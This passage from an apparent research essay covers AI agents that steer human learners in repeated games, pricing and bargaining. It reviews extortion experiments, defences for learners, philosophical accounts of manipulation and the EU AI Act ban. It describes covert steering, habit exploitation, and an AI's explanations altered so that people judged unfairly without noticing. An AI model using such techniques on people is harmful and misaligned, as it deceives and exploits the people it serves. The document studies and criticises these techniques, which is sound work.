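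| Adversary trained on | Tested on model of Q-learning | Tested on model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each figure is the share of choices that went to the target. With the wrong model, most of the adversary's influence disappeared. Researchers have often used Q-learning, a simple kind of learner, to describe people, so a rough resemblance to human learning was not enough here. An agent that plans for textbook learners, such as those in the theorems, may do far worse with people than the theorems suggest.

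Even with the right model, the share fell from 76.4% to 70% when the adversary met real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that these people may have differed from those who provided the training data. They also warn that a model trained on people in ordinary conditions may predict poorly in the unusual conditions an adversary creates. If that happens, they propose collecting new data under those conditions and retraining the model. A company whose agents deal with people every day would collect such data anyway.

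The cursor game shows that a detailed model isn't always necessary. In the third experiment, the machine only compared its own results under two rules, and this worked better for it than estimating people's responses had. But its problem was easier, because it had only one number to adjust, the person's response changed smoothly with that number, and people adapted within seconds. The trust game lasted only ten rounds, so there was no time to try different rules on the same person.

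### Why this is only partial evidence about conventions

Unlike a convention, the machine's optimum in the cursor game doesn't sustain itself. If the machine held its number fixed at zero, the person could cut their cost from 0.096 to 0.087 by moving the cursor to −0.13. The person stays at zero only because the machine keeps reacting according to its rule. But an agent that steers someone to a new convention could stop steering once they got there.

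However, reaching a new convention is likely to be harder. In the cursor game, small changes to the machine's rule brought small improvements, so the machine could reach the optimum step by step. In the demand game, an agent using the same method would get stuck at the equal split, because it would respond only to the effects of small changes.

People also had little reason to resist in the cursor game. They saw a bar rather than a partner demanding more than half of something, and their pay didn't depend on the result. The trust game involved dividing money, but it lasted only ten rounds and started without an established way of sharing. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, the players who overturned a convention were people, not machines.

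None of these experiments therefore tests whether a machine that models human learning can lead people to a convention that favours the machine. To test this, researchers could have people play the demand game repeatedly and pay them what they earned. After a period of equal sharing, some people would face an agent that always gave the best response to their last claim, some an agent that always claimed 6, and some an agent that chose its claims using a model of how people learn. The important comparison is between the last two. If the agent with the model did no better than the one that always claimed 6, its success would show only that people give way to persistence. The agent with the model could still be better in other ways, for instance by giving up sooner on people who would never concede.

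### What pricing software could do

The cursor game has a close parallel in markets where one seller's software can react to a rival within minutes while the rival reviews its prices once a week. Suppose two shops sell similar products at no cost to themselves. Each shop's weekly sales are

12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other shop's price)

The slow shop picks a price each week, and the fast shop's software then sets its own price by a fixed rule. The slow shop doesn't know the rule, but it learns from experience which of its prices earns it the most:

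| Fast shop's behaviour | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's profit | Slow shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops set prices without anticipating a reaction | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Software gives the best response | 4.07 | 4.29 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Software matches the slow shop's price | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Software stays 0.80 below the slow shop's price | 4.80 | 5.60 | 38.4 | 31.4 |

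If the software simply gives the best response, both shops gain a little. The fast shop gains more because it can undercut a price the slow shop has already set, so reacting quickly is not always a disadvantage.

The last rule works like the machine's rule in the third experiment. If the slow shop cuts its price, the fast shop's software cuts its own by the same amount, so the slow shop wins few extra customers. The slow shop learns to charge 5.60, even though this leaves it with slightly less profit than when neither shop anticipated the other. The fast shop earns 38.4, compared with 32.1 from the best single price it could commit to. Customers pay more at both shops, without the shops having to agree on anything. The slow shop responds sensibly throughout.

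This arithmetic doesn't show that any real shop does the same. Price records can show that one seller changes its prices more often than another and charges less, but that seller may also have lower costs or customers who compare prices more carefully, which could explain the difference. To show that software had steered a rival, researchers would need to know the software's rule, or at least find that the rival raised its prices after the software began to follow that rule, and exclude other causes. The bidding data from Bing don't settle the matter either, because they concern how well advertisers adapted to an auction, not whether anyone was steering them.

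## How can a slower learner resist being steered?

The slow shop in the pricing example lost a little profit even though 5.60 was its best price against the fast shop's rule, so a better learning rule would not have helped it. A better rule protects a learner who responds badly to its partner, as in the Top–Bottom game. If the learner already responds well but its partner has fixed the terms, it needs another defence, such as refusing those terms, hiding what it would accept, or declining to adapt.

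### Better learning rules

A learner with no swap regret limits a steering agent to its Stackelberg value, but in the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6 that value is 6, so the learner can still end up with 4. The same is true of every other no-regret rule, because any no-regret learner learns to claim 4 against an agent that always claims 6.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules for a learner who knows its own payoffs but not the agent's. The learner chooses a rule, and the agent then finds its most profitable plan against that rule. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible agent and clearly more against at least one. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

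A learning rule's menu is the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an agent can bring about against it. The agent picks the pattern that suits it best. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, however differently they work, and every other no-regret rule's menu contains that one.

Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights and similar rules often aren't, because in large classes of games some other rule dominates them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues worked out which no-regret rules are Pareto-optimal when the menu has finitely many corners. A learner can safely add patterns to the no-swap-regret menu as long as none of them lowers its payoff to the minimum on that menu. In the Top–Bottom game, the agent's plan leaves a mean-based learner with a payoff of 0, the lowest a no-regret learner can get there, so the plan produces the kind of pattern the learner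 would need to leave out.

Other additions can help the learner. In some contracting problems, both sides gain when the learner uses a rule that the agent can manipulate. There are therefore infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules and no single best one. A learner with a good guess about what the agent wants can add patterns that suit that guess, while keeping its no-regret guarantee in case the guess is wrong.

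Budgets make these guarantees harder to achieve. Suppose an advertiser's bidding software can afford to win only half of the auctions. It can't know whether better opportunities will come later, so no rule can guarantee low regret against every sequence of events. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, designed a rule that still limits what a steering agent can gain. Their benchmark is what the agent could earn by committing to at most two phases, such as heavy spending followed by frugal spending. The agent's total gain over this benchmark grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

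The rule forecasts each action's payoff and how much of the learner's budget it will use, then plays the best response within that budget. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that an event happens in about 30% of the many rounds where the learner forecasts a 30% chance of it. They must also be accurate for each response separately, much as swap regret is measured separately over the rounds where the learner played each action. The learner doesn't need to know the agent's payoffs or even see its moves.

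Fikioris and colleagues also show why simpler defences fail. A learner can be exploited even if it adapts quickly enough to have low regret over every stretch of the game. In one game with three actions per player, an agent whose Stackelberg value is 1/3 can earn about 1/2 per round from such a learner by switching to a new action whenever the learner has fully adapted to the last one. A learner also has to randomise, because an agent that can simulate a predictable learner will win every round of matching pennies.

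The new rule guarantees the learner low regret only over periods when the agent keeps to the same mixed strategy. Software could run the rule, but a person could hardly do so without help. It also would not secure an equal split in the demand game.

### Refusing an extortioner

People can also turn down bad terms even when accepting would earn them more. Much of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can use a "zero-determinant" strategy to enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate zero-determinant strategy gives its user most of whatever the two players gain over mutual defection.

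Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested such strategies on people. Their most extortionate program started by defecting and never cooperated after the person had defected. After the person had cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time if it had also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it had not. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over a long game, the program then enforces

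person's average − 1 = (program's average − 1) / 3

| What the person does | Person's average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The more the person cooperates, the more they earn, so someone who adapts only to raise their own payoff ends up cooperating in every round. Like the slow shop, they have made no mistake, yet the program earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

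A no-regret learner would not give in to this program. Regret compares actions while holding the partner's moves fixed, and in any single round defecting scores higher than cooperating. The learner would therefore learn to defect, and both sides would score 1 per round, which is 0.91 less than the learner would get by giving in.

Extortion also depends on speed. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortioners need to keep to their strategy or change it more slowly than their partners do, as in the Red King models. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can let a host species, like the misers of Frean and Abraham, enslave the organisms living inside it. When everyone adapts at the same pace, extortioners do badly because they always defect against each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning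 isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones.

### How people responded

In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs were a tenth of those above, in euros. The instructions didn't reveal how long the game would last or whether the partner was a person or a program. Against every program, a person earned the most by always cooperating. The earnings per round with the two most extreme programs were as follows:

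| | Program's earnings | Person's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program, if the person always cooperated | €0.37 | €0.19 |
| Extortionate program, in the experiment | €0.19 | €0.13 |
| Generous program, if the person always cooperated | €0.30 | €0.30 |
| Generous program, in the experiment | €0.24 | €0.28 |

The people's earnings in the experiment come from their average total pay, less the €10 that everyone got for turning up.

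The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 facing a generous one. Cooperating 10% less against the most extortionate program cost a person €0.011 per round and the program €0.029, about 2.6 times as much.

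Against the most generous program, the students' cooperation rose from about 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three, while against the most extortionate one it ended at 33%. Too little time to learn that cooperation paid probably doesn't explain the difference, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and simulated a learner who cared only about its own payoff. Such a learner should have come to cooperate with both kinds of program. A learner who also cares about fairness fits the students' behaviour better.

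Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that this resistance can fade. They had 256 students play against the same two extreme programs. They told half of the students that they faced a fixed computer program and the other half only that they faced a "fixed opponent", and they varied the length of the game:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
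|---|---|---|
| Students knew that the partner was a program | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |
| Students did not know | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |

Over 500 rounds with students who knew what they were facing, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. These students cooperated with the extortionate program in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, it averaged 3.13 points, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. Among students who did not know what they were facing, cooperation with the extortionate program fell over the 500 rounds.

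Knowing that the partner was a program may have weakened resistance in two ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. The students also knew the program was fixed, so they could not hope to change its behaviour by punishing it. People who knew they faced an adaptive AI agent would have more reason to punish it, but the experiment did not test this.

Punishment can also fail against people. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. Players who behaved like extortioners to win it did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in protest. Both players defected in 46% of rounds, compared with 24% in pairs without a bonus, and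 average earnings were €0.189 per round instead of €0.231. Extortion paid off only because of the bonus. An AI agent trained to outscore its partner would have a similar incentive to resist punishment.

Extortioners can also benefit from a stronger position. In one version of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, in which players could be replaced, stronger players who extorted their partners averaged 27.1 cents, while their partners averaged 16.1. When the stronger players did not extort, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

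D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people succeeded in extorting others only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down. The 6–4 split is a Nash equilibrium of the demand game, so people may resist it less than the early experiments with programs suggest.

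### Why refusal changes the agent's problem

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A person who refuses to be extorted turns the prisoner's dilemma into a similar game. The agent then has to account for what the person will tolerate, as well as what would earn the person the most.

Suppose the learner in the demand game dislikes being behind, so that each point by which the agent is ahead feels like losing α points. The 6–4 split is then worth 4 − 2α to the learner, and a failed deal is worth nothing:

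| | Value of 6–4 to the learner | Deadlock after 100 rounds of 5–5 | Agent's Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 4 | about 25 rounds | 6 |
| α = 1 | 2 | about 100 rounds | 6 |
| α = 3 | −2 | the learner never gives way | 5 |

The deadlocks assume that the learner follows fictitious play. With α = 1, the agent forgoes a payoff of 500 before the learner gives way, and it needs another 500 rounds to recover it. With α above 2, the agent's best commitment is to claim 5. A no-swap-regret rule would then secure the equal split if the learner counts its dislike of inequality as part of its payoff.

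Refusing unfair terms helps the learner only if the agent can predict the refusal or learn from it. The extortionate programs could do neither, so people gave up about a third of what they could have earned without changing how the programs played. But if a company trained an agent on past dealings with people, the data would include their refusals. If most people refuse unfair terms, the agent may offer fair ones to everybody, including those who would have accepted less. One person's refusal, however, would hardly affect an agent that has learned from thousands of others.

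A learner who cares about fairness may also be able to lead a selfish partner. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a learner that tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that reduce inequality or, when payoffs are nearly equal, raise the total payoff. In a game with two rival conventions, two selfish learners often settled on one convention. If either learner was fair-minded instead, the pair reliably learned to take turns. An AI agent and a person who disagree about meeting times could likewise alternate between early and late slots.

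In the prisoner's dilemma, the fair-minded learner did worse than a selfish one at first and better only after more learning. A learner that cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs. The partners in these simulations made small selfish adjustments and did not plan ahead, so the results don't show how a fair-minded learner would do against an agent that tries to steer it.

### Giving one's own agent the wrong goals

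Someone who negotiates through a learning agent can make that agent tougher by misstating their interests. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied users who each report their goals to a no-regret agent that plays on their behalf. The agents adapt to each other without trying to influence each other, but a user can foresee how the other agent will respond.

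In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. The learning agents reach the equilibrium for the costs that the firms report, which gives these profits at the true costs:

| Reported costs | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| A reports 3/8 and B reports 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
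| Both report 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm A reports a cost lower than its true one, its agent produces more than it should. Firm B's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for A's loss from overproducing. The false report works like a commitment to overproduce. But B has the same incentive, and when each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both earn less than if they had told the truth.

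Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which misreporting leaves both users better off than if they had been truthful.

A user in the demand game could tell her agent that any deal below 5 is worse than no deal. The agent would then behave as if it strongly disliked inequality, even if she would have settled for 4. She risks getting nothing if the other side insists on 6. If both users tell their agents never to accept less than 6, no deal is possible.

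### Misleading an agent that is learning

A learner can also take advantage of an agent that is trying to find out what the learner wants. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, the flexible learner did this by behaving as if it had different payoffs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies the same trick in security games, where a defender learns how to deploy guards by watching where an attacker strikes.

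In their example, one guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B, while the defender loses 1 in both cases. A failed attack is worth 0 to both players. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker can then strike A for an average gain of 1.5, and the defender loses 0.5.

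The attacker has to keep acting as if its false preferences were real, but it loses nothing by this here, because someone who valued both targets equally might also strike A. Gan and colleagues proved that in these games an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the strategy that is safest against the worst possible attacker, a strategy the defender could have worked out without learning anything.

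The defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example, it could guard B slightly less than A whenever the attacker appears to value them equally. An attacker that really valued them equally would strike B, so one that is only pretending must also strike B and gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have gained by being honest.

In the demand game, a person could pretend to have a better offer elsewhere by refusing any split that gives them less than 5. Keeping up the bluff would mean turning down deals they would prefer to no deal, or even leaving. The bluff works only if the agent adjusts its claims to each person. If the agent has settled on claiming 6 from everyone, the person loses those deals without getting a better split.

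### Holding to a fixed claim

A learner's simplest defence is to stop learning and claim 5 in every round. An agent then can't change the learner's claims by starting generously or by making high claims for many rounds. A payoff-maximising agent that detects this will claim 5 too.

A learner loses less by holding out against a greedy demand than against a mild one. If the agent keeps claiming 6, the learner loses 4 points and the agent loses 5 in each round of deadlock, compared with giving way. Whoever wins then gains 1 point per round. If the learner holds out for ten rounds before the agent returns to 5, it needs another 40 rounds to recover the 40 points it lost. If the possible claims are instead 2, 5 and 8, and the agent claims 8, the learner loses only 2 points per round by refusing and gains 3 per round by winning, so it recovers from ten rounds of deadlock in about seven.

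The agent may still be better able to wait. A company can absorb losses on one person that would matter a lot to that person, and it may want its agent to stand firm so that other people give way sooner. If neither side gives way, the learner gets 4 less per round than they would by accepting the worse convention, for as long as the relationship lasts.

People can hold to a fixed claim without help, especially if they choose their minimum before the negotiation starts. They can also refuse unfair terms, as many of the students did, although they may be less willing to once they know they are facing a machine. Bluffing is harder to keep up. A person can't run a no-swap-regret algorithm in their head, but they can apply its main idea crudely by looking back only at the times they accepted an offer and asking whether refusing would have been better.

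Wang and colleagues argue that people can avoid an extortionate strategy like theirs only by leaving the game. In the demand game, a person with an outside offer of 4.5 can leave without winning a deadlock or deceiving anyone, but people with no alternative don't have this defence.

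## When does steering a learner count as manipulation?

Leaving helps only people who realise they are getting a bad deal, and someone who has adapted to an agent step by step may not. Even if the agent did steer them into that deal, it may not have wronged them. Negotiators routinely influence each other, and most people see nothing wrong with that. Influence that goes too far is usually called "manipulation", but philosophers disagree about what the word means.

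### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers someone good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups.

In the first group of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason completely if it worked as well as people imagine, but hardly any everyday tactic does. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Massimo Renzo argues instead that manipulators turn people's ability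 to reason against them, so that people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

The second group treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or too much concern about something trivial, as Iago does to Othello. Supporters disagree about whether the state of mind must be faulty or the manipulator need only think it is. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because it can work without fooling anyone.

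In the third group, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most philosophers who hold this view claim only that some manipulation works this way. Joel Rudinow adds that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. Without some such restriction, nearly all hard bargaining would count as manipulation.

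Noggle has proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition covers every case. He thinks influence can only be more or less similar to the clearest examples of manipulation.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Some of these accounts refer to what the manipulator thinks or wants, so they are hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever sell the most. The algorithm could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The machine that steered people to its own optimum in the cursor game learned in much the same way.

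Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four properties:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training.
- It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, and it separates systematic influence from accidents.
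- Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.
- It causes harm if people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A steering agent has the first two properties almost by definition, so covertness and harm distinguish one case of steering from another. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't.

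*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious, treating covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. It accepts that more covert influence will on average be more manipulative.

### Four ways to steer someone

One AI agent might announce that it will claim 6 in the demand game and keep to it. A second might reward a habit and later profit from it. A third might hide its policy, but the person still responds as well as possible to what they see. A fourth might use similar methods to move both sides to a convention that is better for both.

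| Agent | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Is the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly claims 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes, compared with 5–5 |
| Rewards a habit, then profits from it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, compared with knowing the plan |
| Hides its policy from someone who responds optimally | Yes | No | No | Depends on the comparison |
| Leads both sides to a better convention | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |

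The first agent hides nothing. The person gives way because 4 is better than nothing, so they haven't made a mistake. This could count as manipulation only under the pressure account, and under Rudinow's version only if the agent were exploiting a weakness.

Coercion may be a better description. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which a coercer leaves someone only one acceptable option and relies on them to choose it rationally. This could describe a person with no other partner, but not someone who can get 4.5 elsewhere. If the agent were bluffing and would have returned to 5 after ten rounds of deadlock, its announcement would be a trick.

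The second agent behaves like the one that plays Top and then Bottom, or the seller that gives items away before charging a dollar. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a useful test for such cases: influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

The agent in the Top–Bottom game meets this condition. If a person knew its plan, they would play Left for the first 500 rounds and Mid for the rest, and the agent would lose 1,000 instead of earning 990.

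The steering also counts as manipulation on the trickery account, at least if the learner is a person who comes to expect the agent's early generosity to continue. This holds even if the agent never said it would continue, because people can manipulate others by telling the truth, as Carroll and colleagues point out. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes. The agent's generosity is likewise real, but it is meant to make the person expect something that the agent knows will change.

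### Steering without a false belief

The accounts disagree most about the third agent. In the cursor game, people never saw the machine's rule, and they didn't need any beliefs about the machine, true or false, to end up at the outcome that minimised its cost function.

The machine manipulated people according to the hidden-influence account, but not according to the trickery account, because they had no faulty state of mind. Strudler's condition isn't met either, since the best cursor position would have been the same if people had known the rule.

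A person can be manipulated without believing anything false, as another of Rudinow's examples shows. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on these grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the man manipulated the psychiatrist as well as the officer. He did so by creating a situation in which she had to admit him.

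The political scientist William Riker studied this kind of manipulation in politics and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". One example is gerrymandering, drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. The cursor machine and the pricing software that stays 0.80 below its rival do something similar, because they set things up so that the other side's best choice also serves their own objectives. Some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word "manipulation" for certain ways of influencing someone's mind.

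Hiding the rule may have taken away people's chance to refuse, even if it didn't cause a mistake. Many of the students who played against extortionate programs gave up money rather than reward a partner they found unfair. People can't refuse in this way if they don't know they have a partner. If the cursor machine had explained its aim and rule, some participants might have moved the cursor elsewhere on principle.

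It is also unclear whether the machine harmed anyone, since people did worse than against a machine that copied the cursor but better than in the Nash equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem with recommender systems, which select posts or videos for users. To judge whether such a system harmed someone, one has to choose what to compare it with, such as a random selection, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

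### Steering people for their own good

The fourth agent resembles the shapers that got their partners to hunt stags, which left both sides better off. But a good result doesn't automatically make the method acceptable. Philosophers still argue about "nudges", such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, even when everyone agrees they help. Renzo holds that a well-meaning manipulator still imposes a goal on people who should be free to choose their own.

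An agent that wants to help can usually do so openly. In the example of the two technical standards, each side gets 3 points for matching on the new standard and 2 for matching on the old one. Suppose an agent and a person have used the old standard 100 times, and the person learns by fictitious play. If the agent switches without saying so, the person follows only after 67 rounds. By then each side has lost 134 points, which take another 134 rounds to recover. If the agent can talk, it can suggest that they both switch tomorrow, and if the person agrees, neither side loses anything.

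The second agent couldn't be so open, because its profit depends on secrecy. So if an agent could easily explain its plan but keeps it secret, people have some reason to be suspicious.

People can also ask to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. They suggest developers could ask people in advance how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. But they warn that a company may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

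### Do people notice?

Covert steering would be less of a concern if people usually noticed it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tested whether they do, in a setting without bargaining. People had to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and explained it with scores for how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had counted.

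Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to these recommendations and explanations. For each of the four tasks, they trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions, with accuracy between 65% and 79%. They then altered the scores in the explanations until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They kept the recommendations the same, and the altered scores still had to support them.

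In the first test, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair, for example by getting them to judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones. They compared how often people made each kind of error about the two groups. In three of the four tasks, people who saw altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones. In the fourth, the toxicity task, the difference was only marginally significant.

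Yet people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. The ratings also didn't change when Li and Yin used the same method to help people, although the altered explanations then made decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. So you couldn't tell from the ratings whether someone had altered the explanations, or for what purpose.

These ratings are indirect evidence, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and Li and Yin didn't ask whether anything seemed wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that asking directly can itself lead people to say yes. The results also don't fully apply to bargaining, where a person whose share falls from 5 to 4 will notice the loss but may not realise that the agent planned it, or understand why it made the offers that led to it.

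### Is it just bargaining?

Suppose a woman selling her car waits a week because she expects the delay to make a buyer raise his offer. Like a steering agent, she chose her action for its effect on someone's later behaviour, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them. Open bargaining doesn't fit this definition, because each side knows that the other wants a better price and will choose offers accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that misdirection in games and sport may not be wrong, since it is part of the activity. In experiments on strategic teaching, some people also gave up immediate payoffs to change what their partners did later.

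A defender of the agent can also point out that a ban on foresight would not protect learners. Ben got 6 from Ana without any foresight, because he rarely changed his claim. Every partner influences a learner somehow, so it may seem arbitrary to object only when the partner has thought about that influence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this last argument with an analogy. On a crowded underground train, everyone bumps into other people, but a passenger who uses this to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes has still done something wrong. Similarly, some influence may be unavoidable, but this doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it.

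The defender could reply that passengers haven't agreed to be pushed, whereas negotiators have agreed to let the other side try to influence them. But negotiators agree to this with certain expectations. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. The terms of negotiation were set by people bargaining with other people, who can guess each other's plans, test their guesses and respond in kind. An agent with data on thousands of negotiations may be able to predict how someone will react to almost any series of offers, while that person has seen only a handful of the agent's offers.

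This gap may last, because the agent's developers can learn from every negotiation and most people take part in only a few. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that detailed data about consumers lets companies limit consumers' ability to pursue their own interests. In Renzo's terms, an agent that can predict someone's reasoning well enough can make that reasoning serve the agent's ends. The person still chooses, but the agent has planned around each choice in a way the person can't match.

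But a gap in ability can't be enough to make bargaining wrongful. A chess master who foresees a beginner's moves doesn't wrong her, and experienced estate agents often know what first-time buyers will do before the buyers do. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. Nobody has a general right to a partner who is no better than they are at predicting people. We also shouldn't treat someone as a victim merely because they accepted terms we would have refused. A person who settles for 4 may just want to end the negotiation quickly.

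Still, the beginner loses only a game, and the first-time buyer can ask for advice, hire an expert or look at another house. The gap matters most when people lack such options. It also makes some kinds of steering more effective than others. A better model of people does little for the agent that openly claims 6, because even someone who understood the agent perfectly would still take the 4. It helps a great deal when the agent profits from an old habit, since the agent has to predict how long the habit will last and the person must not see the change coming.

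The objection to a lasting gap is therefore strongest when the agent's profit depends on what the person doesn't know, and weakest when the agent has stated its terms and the person can go elsewhere. The cursor machine is harder to judge because people responded to it as well as they could but had no chance to object to its rule.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. As Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

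1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

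The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The ban can cover a manipulative system even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better feedback from people. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the developer has taken suitable precautions. A company therefore couldn't defend a steering agent just by showing that the agent discovered its strategy by trial and error.

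Ordinary bargaining pressure would probably fail the second and third conditions. A person who faces an open claim of 6 knows what the options are and what each one is worth. The ban can cover people who are aware of the influence but can't resist it, but giving way because 4 is more than nothing is an informed decision. Repeating the claim for 25 rounds raises the person's losses from refusing without making the choice harder to understand. The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion and wants the prohibitions read narrowly.

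The agent that rewards a habit and then exploits it comes closer to manipulation. The Commission counts misleading information as deceptive, and it cites a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how a company presents it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a series of generous offers meant to create a false expectation.

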